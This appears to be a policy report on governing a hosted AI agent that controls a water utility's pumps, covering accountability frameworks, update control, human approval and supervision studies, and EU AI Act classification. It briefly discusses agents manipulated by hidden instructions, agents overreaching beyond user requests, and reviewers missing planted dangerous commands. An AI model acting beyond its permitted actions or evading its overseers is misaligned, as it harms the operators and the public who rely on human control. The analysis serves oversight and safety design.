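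CoSAI addresses autonomy directly, moving accountability away from the user as an agent becomes more independent. It also calls for "exactly one accountable party per activity". The water company's agent would probably be at the fifth of CoSAI's six levels, where people handle only exceptions. At that level, the application developer and the agent platform supplier share accountability for the agent's behaviour, while the customer is accountable for its boundaries, the rules for escalating problems and the means of intervention. This division suits a hosted agent better than the cloud model does, although shared accountability fits poorly with the one-party rule. CoSAI's example of an agent at this level produces scheduled reports, and mistakes in those are much easier to undo than mistakes in a water main.

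By contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) gives an "Agent Owner" ultimate accountability for everything an agent does, which the owner cannot delegate. If the water company is the Agent Owner, it is accountable even for settings it could not have predicted. The two approaches are compatible if the company is accountable to the public for its water and the provider is accountable to the company for the agent.

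### Three official divisions

On 14 November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board published a roles and responsibilities framework for AI in critical infrastructure, according to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The framework divides duties among five groups, which Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* lists as cloud and computing companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. The responsibilities are voluntary and cover 16 sectors. A hosted agent's provider doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups because it develops AI but also makes decisions that the infrastructure operator used to make.

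The framework's standing is now weak. Zupan (2024), in *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI*, told the water sector that DHS intended the framework to be a living document. Four months after its publication, DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) announced the end of the board that had co-written it. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*, lists the framework as adopted. It is best to treat it as voluntary advice.

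CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in OT is more useful to a buyer because it lists what to demand from vendors. It recommends that contracts describe the product's AI features in detail, and that vendors supply an inventory of software components and disclose where their models run. Operators should control the conditions for switching AI features on and off, and decide whether the vendor may train on their data. The list also includes asking about running the product on-premises.

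CISA also wants vendors to tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which the usual notices about security flaws don't cover. This is probably the most valuable item for the water company, because if the agent drains a tank at another utility, the provider may be the only company that knows both customers are at risk.

The list mainly concerns equipment with AI built in, where an operator can disable the AI and keep using the device, but disabling a hosted agent ends the service. The off switch therefore has to work at the operator's gateway, without help from the provider. A small utility may also lack the bargaining power to get everything on the list.

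In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its advice on design is mainly for developers, its advice on development is for developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and daily operation is for vendors and operators. A hosted agent's provider is usually both developer and vendor, so nearly all of the advice applies to it. But the agencies give vendors and operators a single list of tasks for daily operation, such as continuous monitoring and human approval of high-impact actions, and largely leave them to decide who does what.

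### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

According to the same guidance, organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A product that runs the pumps for a region's drinking water is hard to reconcile with that advice.

The agencies wrote for critical infrastructure operators among others, and their warning against giving agents broad access to critical systems makes sense whatever software the agents run. A provider could still object that the agencies focus mainly on IT environments and agents built on large language models, and that they refer readers to the earlier CISA document for governance in OT. This objection is reasonable for a pure optimiser, since one that sends 40 numbers every five minutes cannot be manipulated by instructions hidden in an email, but it fails if the provider has put a language model in the chain of command.

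The risk of the task depends on what the agent can do across the whole network over several hours, and 40 tanks running low together is a serious event. The provider could also argue that action limits make each decision low-risk, since a slightly wrong pump speed lasts five minutes, but this would not show that the task as a whole is low-risk.

The agencies seem to expect some organisations to go further than they advise. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance, it said that agentic systems are increasingly part of mission-critical environments. Much of the guidance, such as its advice on increasing autonomy in stages, would matter less if every agent did only trivial work. The agencies also tell organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency, which fits poorly with a service sold mainly on lower electricity bills.

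On a plain reading of the advice, the water company should not hand all 40 stations to the agent at once. It could begin with a few that have large tanks and a second source of water, where a failure by the agent would not interrupt anyone's supply. Expanding beyond those stations would go against the advice, and the company should record who made that decision and why.

### Who may change the agent?

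An update can alter the settings at all 40 stations within five minutes, without anyone visiting a station. The provider may retrain the agent, change its scores or rewrite the surrounding software. The model supplier may replace the underlying general model, and an agent that learns continuously will change without a formal release.

Official guidance leaves much of the division of tasks to the contract between provider and operator. CISA tells operators to update and validate models regularly, and to test them in simulation before deployment. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that an agent can return to known good behaviour. Neither document sets a notice period for updates or gives the operator a right to refuse them. CoSAI warns that unclear responsibilities in healthcare leave organisations unable to tell who validates model changes, and a water company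 could easily face the same problem.

The contract could set different rules for different kinds of change. The provider should be free to stop the agent or return to an approved version immediately and explain afterwards. A security patch that leaves decisions unchanged could require two days' notice and a replay of past readings showing that the agent issues the same commands. A new model or set of scores could require 30 days' notice and the operator's written consent. Only the operator should be able to loosen the action limits, because they are meant to contain the provider's mistakes.

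For retesting, the new version can run alongside the old one, receiving the same readings while the gateway ignores its commands. Two weeks of parallel running gives the water company 161,280 pairs of station settings to compare. Engineers would look first at the largest differences and at hours of unusual demand. Because the old version still controls the tanks, the comparison can't show what would have happened under the new version's decisions, so the companies also need a simulation, followed by a trial at a few stations. Even a successful trial at three stations is weak evidence about pressure in a pipe that ten stations share, so the rollout should pause again before it reaches the whole network.

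The operator cannot realistically consent to each version if the agent retrains every night. The operator can instead approve the training method, a fixed set of tests that each version must pass, and a limit on how much a version may differ from the last one the operator's engineers reviewed. Comparing each version only with the previous night's would miss gradual change. If every retraining raised the average pressure by 0.02 bar, no single increase would look alarming, but the pressure would be 0.6 bar higher after 30 nights.

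A right of refusal is of little use if the operator cannot tell which version is running. Each command should carry a version number, and the water company's gateway should reject commands from versions the company has not approved. The provider could still mislabel a version by accident. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend cryptographic attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Attestation covers the provider's own software, but it won't reveal a change to a general model that the agent reaches over the internet unless the model supplier offers similar proof.

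If the operator refuses an update, the provider has to maintain the old version, perhaps for one customer, and that version may contain a security flaw or lose accuracy as the pumps wear. A contract might therefore let the operator refuse an update for six months and then require the two companies to agree on a replacement or end the service. The provider cannot honestly promise six months if its model supplier can withdraw the general model after three. The water company should compare the two periods before signing, because if the old model is withdrawn before the new one has passed its tests, the pumps will have to run on the tank-level rules.

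## Can people supervise the agent in practice?

Engineers can take two weeks to check a new version of the agent. Control-room staff have much less time, because the agent sends 40 new settings every five minutes and each one takes effect immediately.

People can oversee those settings in three ways. With prior approval, a person consents before a setting reaches the pump. With live supervision, the agent acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With later review, someone checks what the agent did.

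Whichever form of supervision the company chooses, the people involved need information, time, skill, authority and another way to run the pumps. An employee who approves a setting needs to see the tank level and expected demand, and to know the network well enough to spot a bad choice. Someone supervising live also needs the authority to stop the agent, and fallback control that is ready to take over. Without a fallback, stopping the agent would stop the pumps. Someone reviewing the logs later can spend a week on them but can't undo a burst main, so the review is only useful if it leads to a change in the agent or its limits.

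ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend all three forms. They advise monitoring and interruption while an agent works, and auditing afterwards. They also advise requiring prior approval for actions that have a high impact or where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Organisations should sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which ones need a person's consent. At the water company, a routine change of pump speed would probably need no approval, but draining a tank for cleaning would.

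Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match the form of oversight to the task. They recommend live supervision for steady operation, prior approval for restoring service after a failure, and no routine human involvement in balancing a grid within milliseconds. In a crisis, people should set the goals and limits themselves. The scheme draws on standards and the EU AI Act's oversight rules and has not been tested in trials, but it is useful because the oversight a system needs can change quickly. For example, the same pumps may need only live supervision on a quiet night and prior approval an hour later, after a main bursts.

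### Is there time to step in?

Live supervision can prevent harm only if people finish their work before the harm occurs:

detection + understanding + decision + execution < time to harm

The time available to fix a fault runs from when the fault starts, which may be long before an alarm sounds. Suppose the agent wrongly leaves a pump off, and the tank it feeds falls from 3 metres at half a metre an hour. The low-level alarm sounds two hours later, at 2 metres. Staff spend 20 minutes working out what is wrong, 10 minutes deciding to stop the agent and 30 minutes getting the pump running under the old rules, so the pump restarts three hours after the fault began. Customers would lose their supply after five hours, when the tank reached half a metre, which leaves the staff two hours to spare.

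The level in a smaller tank might fall by 1.5 metres an hour. The alarm then sounds after 40 minutes, and the same hour of human work ends at 100 minutes, exactly when the supply fails. If the tank's gauge has frozen at 3 metres, the alarm never sounds and the first warning may be a customer's phone call. A pressure surge can burst a pipe within seconds, too fast for any person to meet the condition, so the company has to leave surges to automatic limits.

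The company can give staff more time by raising the alarm level or keeping more water in the tank. A second gauge would help with the frozen one, and CISA suggests using alternative sensors and safety thresholds to create points where a person steps in. A hosted agent is likely to lengthen the understanding stage, because the explanation for a setting is on the provider's computers. Staff should therefore be free to stop the agent before diagnosing the fault, which would save 20 minutes for the small tank.

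### Approving 480 decisions an hour

If people approved every decision before it took effect, they would not have to race to stop bad ones, but the company could not staff this. Forty stations with 12 decisions an hour each make 480 decisions an hour. At 30 seconds per approval, that would occupy four people full-time, day and night. Covering those 672 hours a week would take about 18 full-time jobs, before allowing for holidays, at a company that probably bought the agent because it was short of staff. The approvals would also be late. Each person would have ten settings to check in every batch, which would take the full five minutes between batches, so the last pump would get its new setting just as the next batch arrived.

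Staff could instead approve a pumping plan for the next 24 hours and let the agent depart from it only within agreed margins. One person could read such a plan properly in perhaps half an hour.

Another option is to refer only unusual settings to a person. If the gateway holds back 2% of all settings, staff receive about ten an hour. Unusual settings take longer to judge, but even at three minutes each, reviewing them takes only half an hour of work per hour. But the company then depends on the rule that selects the 2%.

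A rule that requires approval only for large changes will miss a slow drift, or 40 small changes that together drain the network. It will also delay a large change needed after a burst main. A rule based on the agent's own confidence fails when the agent is confidently wrong, as it would be with a frozen gauge, and it comes close to letting the agent decide when it needs approval. The company should write the rule itself, run it at its own gateway and include measures for the whole network, such as the number of tanks below half full.

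Even a good rule will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one setting in 10,000 is seriously wrong, which is slightly more than one a day. If the rule refers 2% of all settings and catches 80% of the wrong ones, staff will see about 230 referrals a day, of which roughly one will be wrong. The rule will also miss a wrong setting about every four days. Staff will learn, correctly, that referred settings are nearly always harmless. CISA advises operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones.

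Reviewing settings later also tends to miss rare faults. An engineer who reads a random 100 of the week's 80,640 settings has about a 1% chance of finding a fault that affects one setting in 10,000, but over a 99% chance of finding one that affects one in 20. Random samples are good for finding recurring mistakes, such as running the tanks low every afternoon. To find rare mistakes, reviewers have to choose cases, and ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest starting with those where the agent hit a guardrail or a person refused an action.

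### Experiments in control rooms

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching a screen on which little happens, and they lose skills they seldom use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because staff rarely have to step in.

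Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how well 204 students stepped in when automation failed in simulated air traffic control. Half used software that highlighted aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths, and had to decide for themselves whether to act. The other half used software that separated the aircraft automatically. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

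The students who still had to act for themselves were faster to resolve the conflicts that the software missed. In both groups, students resolved fewer of these conflicts when they felt busier or more tired than usual. The effect of trust was less clear. In this study, students caught more of the software's misses when they trusted it more than usual, but in the team's previous study, higher trust was associated with slower responses.

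The difference in speed agrees with an earlier meta-analysis that Griffiths and colleagues cite. It found that as automation does more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people become worse at taking over from it. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The students' software failed about once every 15 minutes. A pumping agent might go months without a serious failure, so the water company's staff would have much less reason to stay alert. However, they would know their own network far better than students know a simulated airspace.

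When something does go wrong, staff may face dozens of alarms at once. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and split them into four equal groups. The first group had basic alarms, and the second had prioritised alarms. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both of these plus an AI system that detected faults early and suggested how to fix them.

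In the hardest scenario, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. The group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than the group without (p = 0.034). The researchers ran about 30 tests on this pair of groups, so one such result could easily be chance, though several other measures also differed in that scenario. AI support helped people react and recover faster in the two simpler scenarios but made no clear difference to errors in the alarm flood (p = 0.176). With only 21 people left in each group compared, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to expect an AI assistant to make an overload manageable for staff.

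At the water company, one bad update could set off alarms at all 40 stations. A single message that the agent sent wrong settings across the network would be more useful than 40 separate low-pressure alarms. CISA also warns that AI can generate false alarms, which distract staff and can lead to further mistakes.

Evidence from electricity control rooms is thinner. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) developed a thorough way to measure how grid staff respond to a neural network's advice, including variations in heart rate as a sign of mental load, but they tried it on only one pilot participant. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room, which offers staff several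 plans for relieving an overloaded network and leaves them in full control. Research on advisory tools cannot show how well the same staff would supervise an autonomous agent.

Bainbridge's point about training suggests letting staff keep doing the work. The water company could switch a group of stations to manual planning for one shift a week. With four shift teams, each team would get a turn about once a month. These shifts would give up a little of the energy saving. CISA recommends teaching staff to check an AI's output by other means, such as separate sensors or their own senses. An employee who visits a station and reads the level on the side of the tank doesn't depend on the gauge that misled the agent.

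### How people approve an AI agent's actions

Most recent studies of approval involve office or coding agents. The tasks are very different from pumping water, but the reviewer has a similar job, which is to notice the dangerous request in a long series of mostly harmless ones.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an unusually large experiment. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

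Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. Its testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so a water company's staff might do considerably better. The decline during a session is harder to explain this way, and it is a bad sign for anyone approving ten settings an hour through a night shift. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure personally.

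In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may reject some plans that contain no error because they prefer a different approach. The gap still suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single step, which is a reason to have the water company's staff approve the next day's pumping plan.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that people will review carefully if they receive fewer requests. Its example compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who receives 300. The second reviewer is tired by the end and approves a malicious action that the first would have caught. The paper's results come from modelling, not from observing people.

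An experiment with people suggests the opposite. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, such as spending money and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action separately let through about 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first wrote rules for whether the system should allow, ask about or block each kind of action. This group received an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the excessive actions.

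The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually approved the action when the system asked. The designs differed in more than the number of requests, so the shorter queue may not have caused the worse result. But the water company would be unwise to assume that ten referrals an hour will get ten careful decisions. If nobody should ever approve a setting, the gateway should block it without asking.

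According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's usage data, new users of Claude Code use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users appear to be moving from approving actions before they happen to supervising the agent as it works, though the data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

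The water company can test how well its own staff supervise the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect. If employees approve planted errors after two seconds, the company formally requires prior approval, but its staff aren't checking what they approve.

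For live supervision, the same paper measures the time to competent control as well as the time to acknowledge an alarm. Someone might silence an alarm in ten seconds but need another half hour to get the pumps running properly. The company should use the longer time when judging whether people can step in soon enough.

### Who gets the blame?

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over it, while the technology and the companies behind it keep their reputation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

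Something similar could happen at the water company if the agent ran the tanks low overnight and two towns lost their water. An inquiry might find that the one employee on duty had a stop button and silenced an alarm at 02:10. That employee was nominally supervising the agent, but the alarm was the sixtieth of the night, the screen did not show the reason for the agent's settings, and the engineers who had made the penalty for low tanks too small were at home.

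Trained people with real authority do prevent accidents. In February 2021, an employee at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and immediately changed it back. Officials blamed an intruder, but a former city manager later attributed the change to an employee's mistake. Accident reports also make people look worse at supervision than they are, because few people write about the alarms that someone caught.

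The conditions at Oldsmar were favourable to human supervision. The employee was looking at the screen when the number changed, could see that the new value was absurd and could reverse it alone. The county sheriff estimated that the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers. A hosted agent that makes slightly bad choices at 40 stations would be much harder to supervise. The Oldsmar case does not refute Elish's warning, which applies most strongly where a company gives someone responsibility without the information or time to exercise it.

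Before anything goes wrong, a company can run drills to find out whether its staff can supervise the agent. If they catch 18 of 20 planted faults, the company can reasonably rely on them and expect them to be attentive. If they catch three, the managers who keep relying on them deserve more of the blame for the next failure than the person on shift. CISA writes that "humans are responsible for functional safety", and those humans include the people who bought the agent and those who configured it.

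### What the provider's staff can add

The provider's engineers can see the agent's prediction errors, so they may notice trouble before the control room operators do. They can also explain an odd setting over the phone, which helps the operators understand it sooner.

But they have a reason to keep the agent running. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the person who oversees an AI from anyone who benefits when its output is approved.

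The provider's engineers fail that test if the provider's fee depends on energy savings, or if every stoppage counts against its service record. The same paper recommends sharing long or high-stakes supervision among several people so they can rest, and choosing supervisors with the expertise to judge what the AI produces. For this service, the provider would need people who understand pumps as well as people who understand the model.

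One team can watch many customers cheaply, but it can't call them all quickly if a bad update affects every one. With 25 customers and three people on shift, a ten-minute call to each control room would take 83 minutes. By then the small tank in the earlier example would be close to failing. The provider therefore needs a way to stop the agent for every customer at once, and an automatic message that tells each control room what has happened.

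The two teams will sometimes disagree. For example, the provider's engineers might see large prediction errors at 02:00 and want to stop the agent, while control room staff see normal tank levels and want to keep the savings. The contract should let either team stop the agent without the other's consent, because an unnecessary stop usually means only a night of more expensive pumping. Both teams should have to approve a restart, since the provider has to confirm that it has fixed the fault and the operator has to confirm that the stations are ready.

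If the operator and the provider both want the agent to keep running but disagree about a setting, the operator's staff should decide. They can see the plant, and their company answers to the public for the water. The provider can still refuse to run its agent under conditions it considers unsafe, in which case the plant goes back to the old tank-level rules.

Stopping the agent is occasionally riskier than leaving it on, such as when it has let the tanks run low while waiting for cheap electricity. Unless the agent's commands are themselves dangerous, the provider should warn the control room and let its staff decide when to stop the agent.

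### When people are too slow

Some protective actions cannot wait for a person. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of an electricity grid under cyberattack, where a system may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. Regulatory procedures take minutes or longer, a mismatch that Yazdinejad and colleagues call the "governance latency gap". They propose that people decide beforehand what the system may do and when it must involve a person, and examine its records afterwards.

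Yazdinejad and colleagues are right that nobody can approve an action in milliseconds, but a need for speed does not establish a need for software that chooses among several responses. Protective relays have long disconnected faulty electrical equipment without human approval, following fixed rules that engineers can test. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish between these two kinds of automation, and describe fully agentic cyber defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. They also say that current practice would typically prohibit such a system from changing relay protection or operating physical switches without human authorisation.

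A hosted agent is poorly suited to protecting against pressure surges, so the water company leaves that to equipment on site. The speed of a surge is no reason to exclude people from decisions about the next day's tank levels.

Fast protection can also do damage, because isolating a substation may save the rest of the grid but cut off a hospital. Someone has to decide in advance which substations the system may isolate by itself, and control-room staff need a quick way to reconnect one that it isolated by mistake.

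## What does the EU AI Act require of each side?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its detailed duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. The provider of a high-risk agent must manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it once customers are using it. The operator has fewer duties. If the agent only saves energy while separate equipment keeps the infrastructure safe, the Act probably requires very little of either company.

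The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk duties and rewriting a definition that is important for infrastructure. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

### Provider and deployer

Under the Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The company that hosts the water company's agent is a provider. The water company is normally the deployer, because it decides which pumps the agent controls and can stop the agent, even though the software runs only on the provider's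 computers.

The Act applies even if the provider hosts the agent outside the EU. It also covers companies based outside the EU if someone inside the EU uses their system's output, such as a pump setting that a server in Texas calculates for a station in Portugal.

The roles are less clear if the provider sells a fully managed service. If it chooses the objectives, sets the limits and employs the people who watch the agent, it could be using the agent under its own authority, which would make it a deployer as well as the provider. The definition of a deployer doesn't specify how much control the customer must keep, so the contract should record who decides what.

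The Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others. A contract that copies a sentence about "operators" from the Act may therefore impose a duty on both companies when they meant to bind only the one that runs the pumps.

### When is an infrastructure agent high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Its entry on infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, classify an agent as high-risk under this entry only if the provider intends it as a safety component, it serves one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a member state has identified the organisation using it as a critical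 entity.

Critical-entity status comes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on keeping essential services running. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. The draft mentions only two conditions at first and adds critical-entity status as the third a few paragraphs later. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, sets out all three together.

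Digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services and public telecoms networks. An AI system can also be high-risk under the separate product rules for railways and aviation. The Commission excludes safety components in nuclear energy production from the infrastructure entry.

The amount of human control doesn't affect whether an agent is classified as high-risk. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for. A high-risk agent would therefore still be high-risk if the water company's staff approved every setting, and an agent doesn't become high-risk just because nobody approves its actions.

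The Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that does only minor work, such as sorting documents or preparing material for someone else's assessment. An agent that sends commands to pumps is very unlikely to qualify. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a plant does more than minor work.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the compliance vendor Secure Privacy expects regulators to start from them, and reports that the European Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In early September, the Commission's AI Act help page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still presented them as a draft. Buyers should check for a final version before relying on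 the details, particularly because the EU changed the definition of a safety component after the draft came out.

### What the official examples show

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk because it limits physical harm to road users, but a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not. Software that forecasts electricity demand to optimise a grid is also not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions.

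Software that only informs people can also be high-risk, as two similar tools for electricity grids show. Both detect anomalies in operating data and show them to people. One supports decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, and the Commission calls it high-risk. The other gives staff anomalies to check, for example as a basis for improving how the grid runs, and the Commission says it has no direct safety function.

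The difference seems to be what staff do with the output. A missed alert could lead directly to harm if staff rely on alerts to decide whether to shut down part of the grid, but probably not if engineers study the anomalies the following week. But a vendor could sell the same detector for both purposes, and a control room that bought it for later analysis might start using it during emergencies.

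A tool that warns grid staff of an impending outage, so that they can switch loads in time, is not high-risk. The Commission reasons that it is only one precaution among several and that the grid can operate safely without it. The same reasoning excludes a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. Yet the draft's list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts that need replacing, which makes it harder to tell which tools are high-risk. The examples make more sense if the classification depends on what else would prevent harm when the AI fails. The draft supports this reading by advising companies to consider whether a backup system directly protects the infrastructure.

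### The water company's agent, classified twice

If the water company is in an EU country that has identified it as a critical entity, it meets the conditions on infrastructure and status. The classification then depends on whether the company's agent is a safety component.

In one arrangement, the provider sells the agent only to cut electricity costs. Every station has an independent pressure switch and its own controller, which starts the pump if the tank falls to a minimum level. This agent is probably not high-risk, because a bad setting from it would waste electricity but the equipment on site would keep the pressure and tank levels within safe limits.

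The protection against low tank levels matters as much as the pressure switch. Fallback rules that take over only when the agent stops would not help if the agent kept running and drained the tanks. A loss of supply can endanger hospital patients, and when a main loses pressure, dirty water can enter through its leaks. A company that guarded only against high pressure would have a weaker case for calling its agent a mere optimiser.

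In the other arrangement, the company has an ageing main that cannot safely carry more than 5.5 bar. The pressure switches at the stations don't protect this shared pipe, so the company relies on the agent to coordinate the pumps and keep the pressure down. The agent limits possible damage by directly protecting the pipe, which is one of the safety functions in the draft, so it is a safety component and therefore high-risk. The Commission also gives an AI pressure sensor in a water network as an example of a high-risk system.

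The software could be identical in both arrangements, because the Act's requirements depend on its intended purpose. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material define that purpose. A provider that promises on its website that the agent "prevents burst mains" will struggle to argue that the agent only saves energy. According to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes them.

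The provider classifies the system itself, under the supervision of a national authority. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use, so the provider of the energy-saving agent could state that customers may use it only at stations with working, independent protection against high pressure and low tank levels. This condition would support the provider's classification and give the operator a specific instruction to follow.

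### An optimiser that acts alone

The Act would place almost no requirements on the energy-saving agent, even though it acts without anyone's approval and a mistake in it could affect a whole region. The high-risk category is about danger to people, and autonomy alone doesn't establish that danger. The amended Act lists "automation", performance optimisation and service efficiency among the functions that do not make a system a safety component.

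This exclusion is limited, because under the Act an AI system is also a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if the provider sells it only as an optimiser. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that this criterion can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

Under the May draft, this route would cover few infrastructure systems. Its infrastructure chapter says a system should count as a safety component only if it performs one of six protective functions. It excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, while accepting that a malfunction could disrupt the electricity supply. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the July amendment unless the link between a bad forecast and a danger to people is too remote. Because the amendment is law and the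 draft is not, a provider should test its agent against both.

The result may depend on whether "failure" means failure with the safeguards working or without them. If lawyers ignore the safeguards, almost any agent that runs large pumps could be high-risk, because without pressure switches its mistakes could burst pipes. If they count the safeguards, the agent's legal status depends on equipment that the operator owns and the provider may never have seen. Counting them is the better reading, since it fits the draft's advice on backup systems and reflects what would really happen. But a safeguard should count for little if it isn't actually independent of the agent, as when a pressure switch shares a faulty sensor with it.

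The opposing side's best argument comes from one of the Commission's high-risk examples, a traffic-light controller whose main selling point is better flow on busy roads, much as the agent's is cheaper pumping. Traffic signals normally have separate protection against showing green to conflicting directions, but the Commission doesn't discuss it in that example. A regulator could argue from this example that an agent which directly moves critical equipment is a safety component even when something else guards against its worst mistakes.

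### An operator may keep its status to itself

The provider has to classify its agent before a customer starts using it. But under the Commission's reading, the classification depends partly on whether the customer is a critical entity, which the customer doesn't have to reveal. Governments have good reason to keep the names of critical entities confidential, since a public list could help an attacker choose a target.

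The European Commission offers two ways around this. A provider can build its agent to the high-risk standard for all customers, or an operator can demand compliance in its purchasing documents without explaining why. Both could work for a new purchase, but they work less well if an agent already serves 25 utilities and three of them turn out to be critical entities. The provider would then have to bring the shared service up to the high-risk standard or build a separate version for customers it cannot identify.

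Keeping quiet about its status could also harm the operator. The provider might sell a pressure-keeping agent and state clearly in all its material that critical entities must not use it. If the water company uses it anyway without disclosing that it is a critical entity, it may have changed the agent's intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties in place of the seller.

An operator can also become a critical entity after it signs the contract. The water company should therefore ask for high-risk compliance from the start, or at least for a right to demand it later at an agreed price, neither of which requires it to disclose anything.

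Oddly, the status condition could also leave one of two towns that depend on the same pressure-keeping agent without the Act's safeguards, because its utility isn't on the government's list. A court might not accept the condition, because the Annex III entry mentions the supply of water but not critical entities. The Commission gets the condition from the Act's reference to the directive. A small utility that is not on the list therefore shouldn't assume that its agent will always fall outside the category.

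### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for infrastructure and the other uses in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products with their own EU safety rules begin on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and would take effect three days later.

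Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, as both McCann FitzGerald and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explain. However, systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Many European water services belong to local government, so a utility should find out whether it counts as a public authority. A city's own water department probably does, but this is less clear for a company whose shares the city owns.

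The exemption suits equipment that is finished when it leaves the factory. Under the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully put one unit into service before the deadline can keep supplying others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A hosted agent has no units in this sense. All its customers may use one service, which the provider retrains every night and updates every month.

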